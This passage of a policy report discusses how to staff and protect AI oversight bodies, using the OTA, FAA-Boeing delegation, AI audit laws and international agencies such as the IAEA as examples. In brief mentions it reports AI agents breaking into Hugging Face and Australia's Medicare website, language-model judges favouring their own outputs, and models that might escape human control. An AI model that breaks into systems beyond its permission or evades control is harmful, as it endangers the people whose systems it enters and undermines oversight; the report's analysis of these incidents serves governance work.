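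Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, and wanted to start with Congress's own. Some had distrusted the OTA since it questioned whether President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space could work. Others complained that its reports often took more than a year, by which time Congress had already voted. The Republican Amo Houghton persuaded the House to save the office, but the final spending bill gave it only enough money to close down, which it did in September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the OTA, so the office could reopen if Congress funded it again.

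The political scientist Bruce Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the Office of Technology Assessment survived for two decades by staying neutral, because it had to serve both parties. Neutrality also left it with few passionate defenders, since it helped many members a little but few relied on it for their day-to-day work.

Legal status and a balanced board were therefore not enough to protect the OTA. The FDA has been more secure partly because drug companies need its approval to sell new products, so closing it would disrupt their business. The GAO lost many staff in the 1990s but survived because it had a broader job than the OTA and more members of Congress relied on its audits. It also took over some of the OTA's role. An AI testing centre would be harder to abolish if other agencies used its results every week. For instance, the cybersecurity agency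 could base its warnings on them, and the Pentagon could require them before buying a model. Quick, short reports would also help, since the OTA's thorough ones often came too late.

### How companies can influence their overseer

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribes when the industry pays the regulator's bills, when staff hope to work for a company they are supposed to check, or when the regulator knows only what companies tell it and gradually adopts their view of what is normal.

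For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems politicians discuss, and 13 described direct lobbying. Ten mentioned influence through academic research, which companies often fund, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The interviews show what informed people worry about, but not how often companies changed a decision. Some experts were concerned about too little regulation, which could also have other causes, such as honest doubts about whether rules would work.

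Standard-setting offers more direct evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half of the members of the European committee writing standards for the AI Act came from companies or consultancies. Companies know how their systems work, so a committee without them would write worse standards. But smaller organisations can rarely afford to send someone to years of meetings. Companies that follow the finished standards will generally be presumed to comply with the law.

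OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISSI more money and backing, according to ABC News. The centre does need money, and OpenAI may sincerely want it to succeed, but a well-funded centre with no power to penalise anyone would also suit a company that hoped to avoid a regulator. The request is not evidence of capture, but it would be a problem if the centre began to rely on OpenAI's lobbying for its budget.

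### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it could have changed at CAISSI | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the director | Once in post, a director could be dismissed only for a stated reason | The government leaves the post empty or ignores the limit |
| Duty to publish | A summary of each evaluation would have appeared by a set date | Officials classify too much or publish too little detail |
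| Legal status | Moving the centre's main tasks to the White House might have needed a vote | The legislature keeps the law but stops the money, as with the OTA |
| Outside review | Reviewers with security clearances could have checked whether anyone changed a finding | Reviewers can only recommend, often a year or more later |

Fixed terms look weaker in the United States than they used to. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve five-year terms, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one member, Christopher Hanson, who had about four years left. That year the Supreme Court also let the president remove members of other independent commissions while their lawsuits continued. Fixed terms are more useful in countries whose courts enforce them. They protect a director from ministers, but they don't address the conflict of interest of a director who hopes to join an AI company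 next.

A duty to publish helps protect an overseer from political pressure and capture, because outsiders can compare its findings with their own tests and with companies' claims. The US government's car safety agency already publishes its crash tests. General freedom-of-information laws are a poor substitute. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A campaign group sued for related documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but officials then withheld the most important ones (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

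Congress could instead require a public summary within, say, 60 days of each evaluation, stating which model the centre tested, which dangers it tested for and the overall result. Details that might help an attacker would go to the relevant committees in a classified annex. The law could require officials to give a written reason for any delay to the summary, and GAO could check those reasons once a year. A few staff could do this work, so even a centre with a budget of $20 million a year could afford it.

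## Extending a small staff with auditors, company inspectors and AI tools

A public overseer will probably always have fewer engineers than the companies it oversees. It can make up some of the difference by delegating, which means letting private bodies or a company's own employees carry out checks on its behalf. But it still needs enough experts of its own to tell whether those checks were done carefully.

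### How Boeing employees certified Boeing aircraft

For most of its history, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), founded in 1958, has let engineers who work for manufacturers approve parts of new aircraft. For decades it chose these engineers individually, and they reported to FAA specialists. Rules issued in 2005 let manufacturers run their own units of these engineers instead, and Boeing's unit opened in 2009. Boeing chose its members, who reported to Boeing managers.

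About 1,500 Boeing employees eventually worked in the unit, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them, or one overseer for every 33 employees. Even if each overseer had spent 1,500 hours a year on nothing else, they could have given each employee's work only about 45 hours a year, less than an hour a week.

In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft from 1967. Its larger engines could make the nose rise too steeply in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019 false readings set off the software repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

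The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) faults Boeing for design errors and secrecy, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote it after an 18-month investigation, found several cases in which Boeing delegates had not told the FAA about safety problems. According to Business Jet Traveler, one delegate raised concerns inside the company in 2016, but they did not reach the FAA or lead to adequate changes. Boeing also did not disclose a test in which its own pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a software fault. Federal guidelines assume that pilots react within four seconds, but no rule required Boeing to share the result.

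More overseers would not have solved everything. FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the plane's certification had followed the rules, which the House committee took as evidence that the rules were flawed.

Congress changed the system in December 2020.

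| Problem | What the 2020 law changed |
|---|---|
| Boeing chose its own delegates | The FAA must approve each new delegate at makers of large aircraft and assign its own staff to advise them |
| Delegates worked under company pressure | Managers may not interfere with delegates, and employees who report safety problems have legal protection |
| The FAA did not fully understand MCAS | Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command |
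| Boeing made poor assumptions about pilots | The FAA must review such assumptions before it delegates decisions on a new critical feature |

An expert group created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that reduced interference, but that managers could still retaliate against delegates. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. Better design approval would not have caught this manufacturing error.

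### The case for delegation

The FAA replied to the committee that its certification processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", as AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports. The agency's head, Stephen Dickson, denied that the system was broken but conceded that it could improve, according to Good Morning America. Large American passenger airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in the nine years before the first MAX crash. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself instead of delegating some of it.

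Most of the aircraft in that safety record were certified under the older system, in which the FAA chose the delegates and dealt with them directly. The record is therefore better evidence for delegation in general than for delegation to a unit that the manufacturer runs.

Delegation suits familiar work best. An engineer who tests the strength of an aircraft seat has a standard method and a clear pass mark, but MCAS was new, and few people outside Boeing understood it. The most worrying abilities of frontier models are new too. An AI regulator should probably test those itself and delegate routine checks, such as whether a company keeps proper records of incidents.

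### Auditors that AI companies hire

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

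In December the companies accepted deadlines of 31 December 2026 for each to hire an auditor and 31 January 2027 for each to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors may therefore start work before there are standards for them to check, and they have no deadline for finishing.

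Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what counts as independence. A firm could help a company design its safety controls and then audit them, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of the audit. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and could gain business from stricter requirements, but the accord does lack these definitions.

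Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. From January 2028, companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, examines its internal controls and identifies any serious departures. The company must give the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, and publish a summary and a redacted version within 30 days. Under the White House accord, by contrast, the findings go to the company's own board.

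The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the larger penalty equals about 80 minutes of revenue.

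An Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company has followed the law and its own safety plan. A company could pass with a plan that meets the legal requirements but relies on weak tests. The state therefore needs someone who can read an audit report and notice what the auditor should have asked.

### How many good auditors there are

There is no reliable count of the firms that can audit a frontier developer. Groups such as Apollo Research already test models, and accounting firms already audit companies' controls, but few organisations can do both. Bramwell (2026) argues in the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist, which is a slight exaggeration. According to Desai, the American accountants' professional body has begun to offer audits of company controls together with technical tests of AI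 agents, which assessors repeat every quarter.

Even skilled assessors lack dependable methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure. Its companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company might use a favourable but narrow audit to defend itself after an accident.

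Many of the experts own shares in AI companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on what else an auditor may sell to the companies it audits, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

An auditor's independence can also depend on who supplies its equipment. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. OpenAI could have made the investigation much smaller by offering fewer credits, though this does not show that METR softened its findings. The credits were worth 4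 percent of the US testing centre's regular annual budget, so a government could pay for a few such inquiries a year, but not dozens.

### Why it matters who chooses and pays

The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment there with 473 factories. Under the normal system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

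For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had other staff repeat some of the measurements and later paid bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

Repeat checks would be less conclusive for AI than for chimney smoke, because it is harder to measure whether a model is dangerous. The experiment also cannot show which of the changes mattered most, but a government could copy all of them without new science. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit assessors and provide funding, because safety claims still rely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select.

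### Certification bodies and scientists in the EU

The EU's AI Act lets the makers of most high-risk AI systems assess their own compliance. Outside certifiers, which the Act calls notified bodies, mainly check some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. The maker usually chooses and pays the certifier, which can examine documents, data and, if necessary, the model itself. The certifier must have liability insurance, but the maker remains responsible for the product.

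Certifiers can be hard to hold responsible. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality controls of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to examine the implants or make surprise visits, although they had to act on signs of a problem. A French appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021, eleven years after the implants came off the market. A regulator that relies on certifiers for AI should state in advance what they must inspect.

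The EU AI Act does not require a certificate for general-purpose models, but the EU's code of practice generally requires makers of the most capable models to use independent outside evaluators. They can go without if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified, so a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's reliance on standards and codes that industry helps to write could weaken the limits on AI agents.

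The scientific panel is the EU's alternative to auditors that companies hire. The European Commission selects the panel's 60 experts, who must be independent of AI companies, and pays for the work it asks them to do. They can formally alert the AI Office to a model they think poses a serious risk across the EU. If the Commission appoints some of them to evaluate a model, those experts can use the Commission's legal right of access to it.

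Most of these experts have other jobs. If each gave 20 days a year, the panel would supply 1,200 days of work, as much as five or six full-time staff. The panel can improve the AI Office's judgment on hard questions, but it cannot do much of the everyday checking. The Commission has not yet used its new powers to evaluate a model, so nobody knows how well the arrangement works under pressure.

### Licensed verifiers competing under government targets

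The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate at which a model may give dangerous help, and license private verifiers to make sure developers meet it. Every developer would have to hire a verifier but could choose which one. Verifiers would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and take away the licences of those that failed.

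Verifiers could pay higher salaries than the government and change their methods without waiting for a new law. But they could compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their investments. There are only about five frontier developers, so a verifier that upset one customer might lose a fifth of its income. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lenient verifiers, so the government would still need its own testers. It would also need a measurable target, and no measure exists for many AI risks.

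California considered a scheme of this kind in SB 813. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California State Assembly. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, suggests that an early draft might also have protected developers of certified models from some lawsuits. Amendments in August 2026 removed the commission and the state standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the amendments but called the bill premature.

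GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law that the governor signed on 9 September. By January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. Verifiers may take payment from the companies they assess, but the payment may not depend on the result. Companies do not have to hire a verifier. If an AI system harms someone, an audit is relevant in court but does not settle the case.

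The result is a list of approved verifiers, without the requirement that companies hire one or the government targets that Hadfield and Clark wanted. The list may still be useful, because other governments could require audits from verifiers on it. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend how to license auditors.

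The table compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Access | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | Not specified | The accord adds none |
| Illinois audits | The company | The company | Set by law | The state can fine the company |
| California verifiers | The company, from a state list | The company | Left to the contract | The company stays liable; a verifier can lose its designation |
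| EU certification bodies | Usually the company, from an official list | The company | Documents, data and, if necessary, the model | The company is responsible for the product; courts may hold the certifier liable too |
| EU scientific panel | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission's legal powers | The Commission can fine the company |
| Regulatory markets | The company, from licensed verifiers | The company | Set by the licence | A verifier can lose its licence; the law would have to settle the rest |

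The scientific panel is the only case in which a public body both chooses and pays the checker. Illinois or California could move closer to that model by collecting audit fees from companies and assigning the auditors itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, which would improve their access but would not settle who selects them.

### Regulators' own AI tools

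AI can also do some of a regulator's work, such as making a first assessment of licence applications. Nay and Paredes recommend this in The Regulatory Review but do not report any results from trying it.

The evidence is better on choosing whom to inspect. In *Machine learning for environmental monitoring* (2018), Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks used past records to predict which American facilities would fail a water-pollution inspection. They estimated that sending inspectors to the riskiest facilities could find more than seven times as many violations. With more realistic limits, such as keeping some chance of inspection for every facility, the estimate fell to twice as many. Both figures come from old data, and the method needs thousands of past inspections, which no AI regulator has.

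Language models can read documents without such records, but they make mistakes. In 2025 the FDA introduced an assistant called Elsa, and a reviewer in the pilot said it cut three-day tasks to minutes. Weeks after the launch, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had made up studies. Checking every reference means saving less time than the pilot suggested, but a reviewer who skips the checks may approve a drug on false evidence.

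An AI tool would save only some of the work of handling incidents. In the earlier example of a regulator that receives 400 reports a year, suppose a tool let staff skip the 300 that look least serious. At half a day each, that would save 150 of the 1,320 working days, or about 11 percent, because investigations take up most of the time.

The tool might also dismiss two serious reports among the 300. If staff read a random tenth of the dismissed reports, they would have about a 19 percent chance of finding at least one of the two. A better safeguard is to test the tool on old reports whose outcome is known, and to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

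Many of the best models belong to the companies that an AI regulator oversees. A regulator that uses OpenAI's model to read OpenAI's documents may reveal its questions to the company and could lose access to the tool during a dispute. The model may also overrate output from its own model family. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models tended to rate their own summaries above others that human judges considered equally good. The models they tested are now old, but newer ones may have the same problem.

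A small staff still needs AI tools, even imperfect ones, because it has no other way to check such large numbers of records. OpenAI found the break-in at the Australian Medicare website by reviewing billions of past agent runs. At one minute per run, checking a billion of them would take one full-time employee more than 10,000 years.

A regulator can reduce its dependence on any one company by comparing the answers of models from competing companies. It can also run an openly available model on its own computers, which keeps its questions private, although such models are usually somewhat less capable. Both approaches require engineers who can set up the models and investigate when their answers differ.

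## What international organisations can do, and what they lack

A national regulator has little control over a model that a company develops in another country. In 2026, for example, an American company's agent broke into Australia's Medicare website, and no agreement required anyone to warn the Australian government. An international organisation could help in such cases, but only with the powers, money and access that governments agree to give it.

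### Five jobs for an international body

| Job | Staff | Access | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | A few organisers and dozens of outside scientists | Mostly published research | Governments set up the panel but need not agree with its findings |
| Set standards | Technical staff and committees of national experts | Knowledge of how companies build and test models | Governments agree on a text, then each decides whether to apply it |
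| Verify compliance | Inspectors, analysts and laboratories | Sites, records and equipment | Each inspected country must sign an agreement and keep cooperating |
| Pass on warnings | A duty desk that never closes | Reports from governments and companies | Someone must be willing to admit a problem |
| Help countries build capacity | Trainers and advisers | The country's own regulators | The country must ask for help, and donors must pay |

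Governments can agree quickly on a task when it requires little of them. In April 1986 the Soviet Union did not disclose the Chernobyl nuclear accident for more than two days, until a Swedish power plant detected the fallout. By September, governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect others, and it took effect a month later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed and could receive the notices.

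AI incidents are harder to detect from abroad than nuclear accidents. Sweden could measure the radiation from Chernobyl without Soviet help, but a government may never learn that a foreign company's AI agent has accessed its computers. A warning system for AI would therefore depend more on companies to monitor their systems and report incidents honestly.

### What existing bodies have to work with

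The figures below are rounded and come from 2023 to 2025.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | About 2,500, including roughly 280 inspectors | More than €400M, of which about €160M is for verification | Inspect nuclear sites |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | About 500 | About €80M | Inspect chemical plants and military sites |
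| Support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention | 4 | About $2M, including meetings | Organise meetings and collect countries' reports |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | About 15, plus hundreds of unpaid scientists | Less than $10M | Review research |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | About 800 | More than C$100M | Set standards and audit national regulators |

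The chemical and biological weapons bodies differ so much in size because governments agreed to inspections only for chemical weapons. Countries spent more than six years negotiating inspections for biological weapons, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. Biology is hard to inspect because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. AI has the same problem, because a data centre looks the same from inside whether its computers are being used to design medicines or plan cyberattacks.

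The OPCW shows that international inspectors can enter private businesses. It carries out roughly 240 inspections of chemical plants in a normal year. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country. That country may hide sensitive equipment but may not refuse the visit. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. In the United States, the law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate approved the convention on condition that inspectors' samples not leave the country.

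ICAO's work is the closest to regulatory capacity because its auditors examine governments instead of companies. They check whether a country's aviation regulator has adequate laws, qualified staff, technical guidance and a working inspection system. ICAO cannot fine a country that does badly, but other governments read the results. After auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. ICAO removed its warning about Thailand in 2017, after the country had re-examined its airlines.

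### How nuclear inspectors get into a country

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors visit to count and measure the material, take samples, and install cameras and seals that show whether anyone has moved it. Analysts then compare the results with the country's declaration and other evidence, such as satellite images.

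The IAEA mostly recruits inspectors who have a degree in science or engineering and several years of relevant experience. They begin with about three months of training, which includes practice at nuclear plants. Before an inspector can work in a country, the agency sends that country's government the inspector's name, nationality and qualifications. The government normally has 30 days to accept or refuse.

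About 140 countries have also accepted a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol. The IAEA developed it after the 1991 Gulf War revealed that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Under the protocol, a government that does not object to an inspector within three months is considered to have accepted that person. Inspectors can also visit places where the country has declared no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice.

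Governments can still obstruct inspections. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, which the rules allowed. In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites. The IAEA's board reported this to the UN Security Council, which can impose penalties unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later.

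An AI inspectorate would be easier for governments to weaken by rejecting inspectors, because so few people understand how developers train frontier models. If it had twelve such specialists and a government rejected four, a third of them could not work in that country.

The treaty also exempts the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, from full inspections. The IAEA may inspect only the civilian sites that these five offer. Almost all frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so an AI agency would need much more access to those two countries than the IAEA has ever had.

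### What the United Nations has set up for AI

The United Nations created a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments in August 2025. According to the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They may not prescribe policy, and their remit excludes military AI.

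The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works much faster than its counterparts in other fields. It first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The climate panel takes six to seven years over each round of reports, according to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. According to the AI panel's *Preliminary Report*, safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities, and by the time the evidence on a danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

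The AI panel saves time partly because governments do not approve its findings. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to reject the conclusions later. In negotiations over the AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in its administration and membership, while richer countries opposed giving them any influence. The resulting arrangement protects the scientists from government influence, but governments may find it easier to ignore a report they had no part in.

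The panel's independence from industry is less certain. Oweke points out that four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Members must disclose such interests, but the resolution sets no rules for handling them. The resolution also encourages companies to donate to the panel, as long as the donations are public. The panel should probably refuse money from developers whose models it discusses.

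The annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, was first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries took part, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). A five-minute statement from each country would have taken up about 14 hours of the two-day meeting. The Dialogue cannot make rules, and its official product is a summary by the two chairs. Before the second meeting, in New York in May 2027, the chairs are supposed to look for priorities that governments can agree on.

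Three legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! found little agreement on principles in the countries' statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay mentioned human rights, while Japan, Turkey and the main group of developing countries did not. The countries also said little about where they could prevent AI from threatening peace. The most promising common theme was universal access to AI technology and the ability to govern its use.

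### Smaller groups with more technical expertise

The UN panel overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned after hosting a summit on AI safety in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads both. More than 100 experts contributed to the report's second edition, published in February 2026. The report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the panel also covers subjects such as farming, culture and jobs. They could share much of the work of collecting evidence. The report has the advantage of a secretariat at UK AISI, which tests models, while the panel has members from every region.

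National evaluation institutes have their own network, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*. China is not a member of the network, which consists of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

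The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and has completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers choosing tests, getting a model's best performance, keeping records and making results comparable, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Comparability matters because two institutes that set different token limits can test the same model and reach different conclusions.

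Individual members have also published advice. France's institute recommends identifying the decision a test will inform before spending money on it, and starting with cheap tests. Canada's favours openness about methods but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon. These papers could save a new institute months of trial and error, but the network cannot force companies to hand over models or members to share their findings.

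Members also have their own interests. In February 2026 the American testing centre promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026). That is normal for a government agency, but it could make a joint finding about a Chinese model less persuasive in countries that trust neither the United States nor China.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has permanent staff and regular funding from its members, which are mostly rich countries. It published widely used AI principles in 2019, tracks AI incidents reported in the news, and publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they manage risks. It does not inspect the companies to check those answers, and its tracker will miss incidents that companies keep secret.

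| Arrangement | Members | Secretariat | Money | Output by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | UN digital office, with staff from two other UN agencies | Existing UN budgets and donations | A preliminary report |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and others taking part | UN staff | Existing UN budgets and donations | One two-day meeting |
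| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts | UK AISI | Mainly the British government | Two full reports |
| Network of evaluation institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Britain coordinates | Mostly members' own budgets | Joint tests and one guidance document |
| OECD's AI work | Mostly rich countries | Permanent OECD staff | Members' contributions | Principles, an incident tracker and company reports |
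| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Not announced | Not announced | Talks and a plan for an incident channel |

### The channel between the United States and China

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. The proposal left out American limits on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Five days later, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's government confirmed both in almost the same words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

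Bessent said in November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen that month and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

Neither government has explained how the channel will work. A week after Bessent's remarks, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel may also be fragile. China's commerce ministry described the first AI talks as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so a tariff dispute could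 interrupt the AI talks.

A line of communication is useless if nobody answers. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The nuclear risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 are a better model, because their staff were on duty day and night and exchanged messages in agreed formats. Governments could agree on a format for AI alerts that covers which systems are in danger, whether the incident is still going on and what the other side should do, without revealing how the attack worked.

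Even a well-run channel would help only its two members. If an American AI agent broke into a hospital network in Brazil, neither government would have to tell Brazil. The World Internet Conference found particularly clear gaps in how countries share information about risks and practise their responses together.

### Votes, salaries and unpaid bills

International bodies often decide by consensus, so a single government can stop a decision. Negotiators can avoid this by leaving difficult points vague. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN panel and passed a resolution that did not specify how the panel should set its own procedures. Majority voting lets international bodies go further, but it cannot make the losing side cooperate. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let its staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, despite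 Russia's opposition.

The United States joined the consensus that created the UN panel, but in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members, whom the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. An American official objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had selected them, and said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Inquirer. The objection about authority would apply much more strongly to an agency with inspectors, since the panel has no authority over anyone.

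Requirements for geographic balance also limit whom these bodies can choose. The UN selected its panel from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, but the limit of two members per country excluded many qualified Americans and Chinese. This does little harm to a panel that reviews published research, and governments may find a report easier to trust if its scientists come from every region. Such a limit would do more harm to a laboratory that needed thirty people who had worked on frontier models, since most people with that experience live in a few countries.

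Pay makes the shortage worse. The UN aims to pay its professional staff somewhat more than the American federal civil service does, but federal pay is so far below what leading AI companies offer that a premium of 10 or 20 percent makes little difference. International bodies also struggle to keep experienced staff. The OPCW generally limits its staff to seven years, which prevents a permanent bureaucracy but forces out inspectors who have become good at their work.

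Many governments pay their UN contributions late or not at all. UN rules have made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to return unspent money to its members, even when it went unspent because they had paid too late. Under the founding resolution, Guterres had to support both the panel and the Dialogue within existing resources. When he presented the panel's members in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a journalist pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month of the first Dialogue. Guterres replied that he expected to find funding because the subject was of global interest.

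UN agencies also compete for limited funding. Oweke describes them lobbying governments to strengthen their own mandates at the expense of others. Governments did not want the UN's digital office to run the panel's secretariat alone, but that office now coordinates it, with staff from the UN's telecommunications and education agencies.

More money would not change where AI companies are based. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite an estimate that almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States, and note that most developing countries had no part in the OECD's AI principles and similar frameworks. Even an international body that admitted all of these countries would need the American or Chinese government's agreement to get access to a frontier model.

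### The case for a new inspection agency

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. The new agency would inspect systems, require audits and check compliance with safety standards. Guterres welcomed the idea the following month but said that only UN members could create such an agency.

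The strongest reason for an inspection agency is that rivals may accept limits only if each can check that the other is keeping to them. Suppose the United States and China would both prefer to delay training a model that might escape human control, but each expects the other to go ahead. Neither will rely on the other's promise to wait, but both might wait if inspectors could confirm that no such training was taking place in either country.

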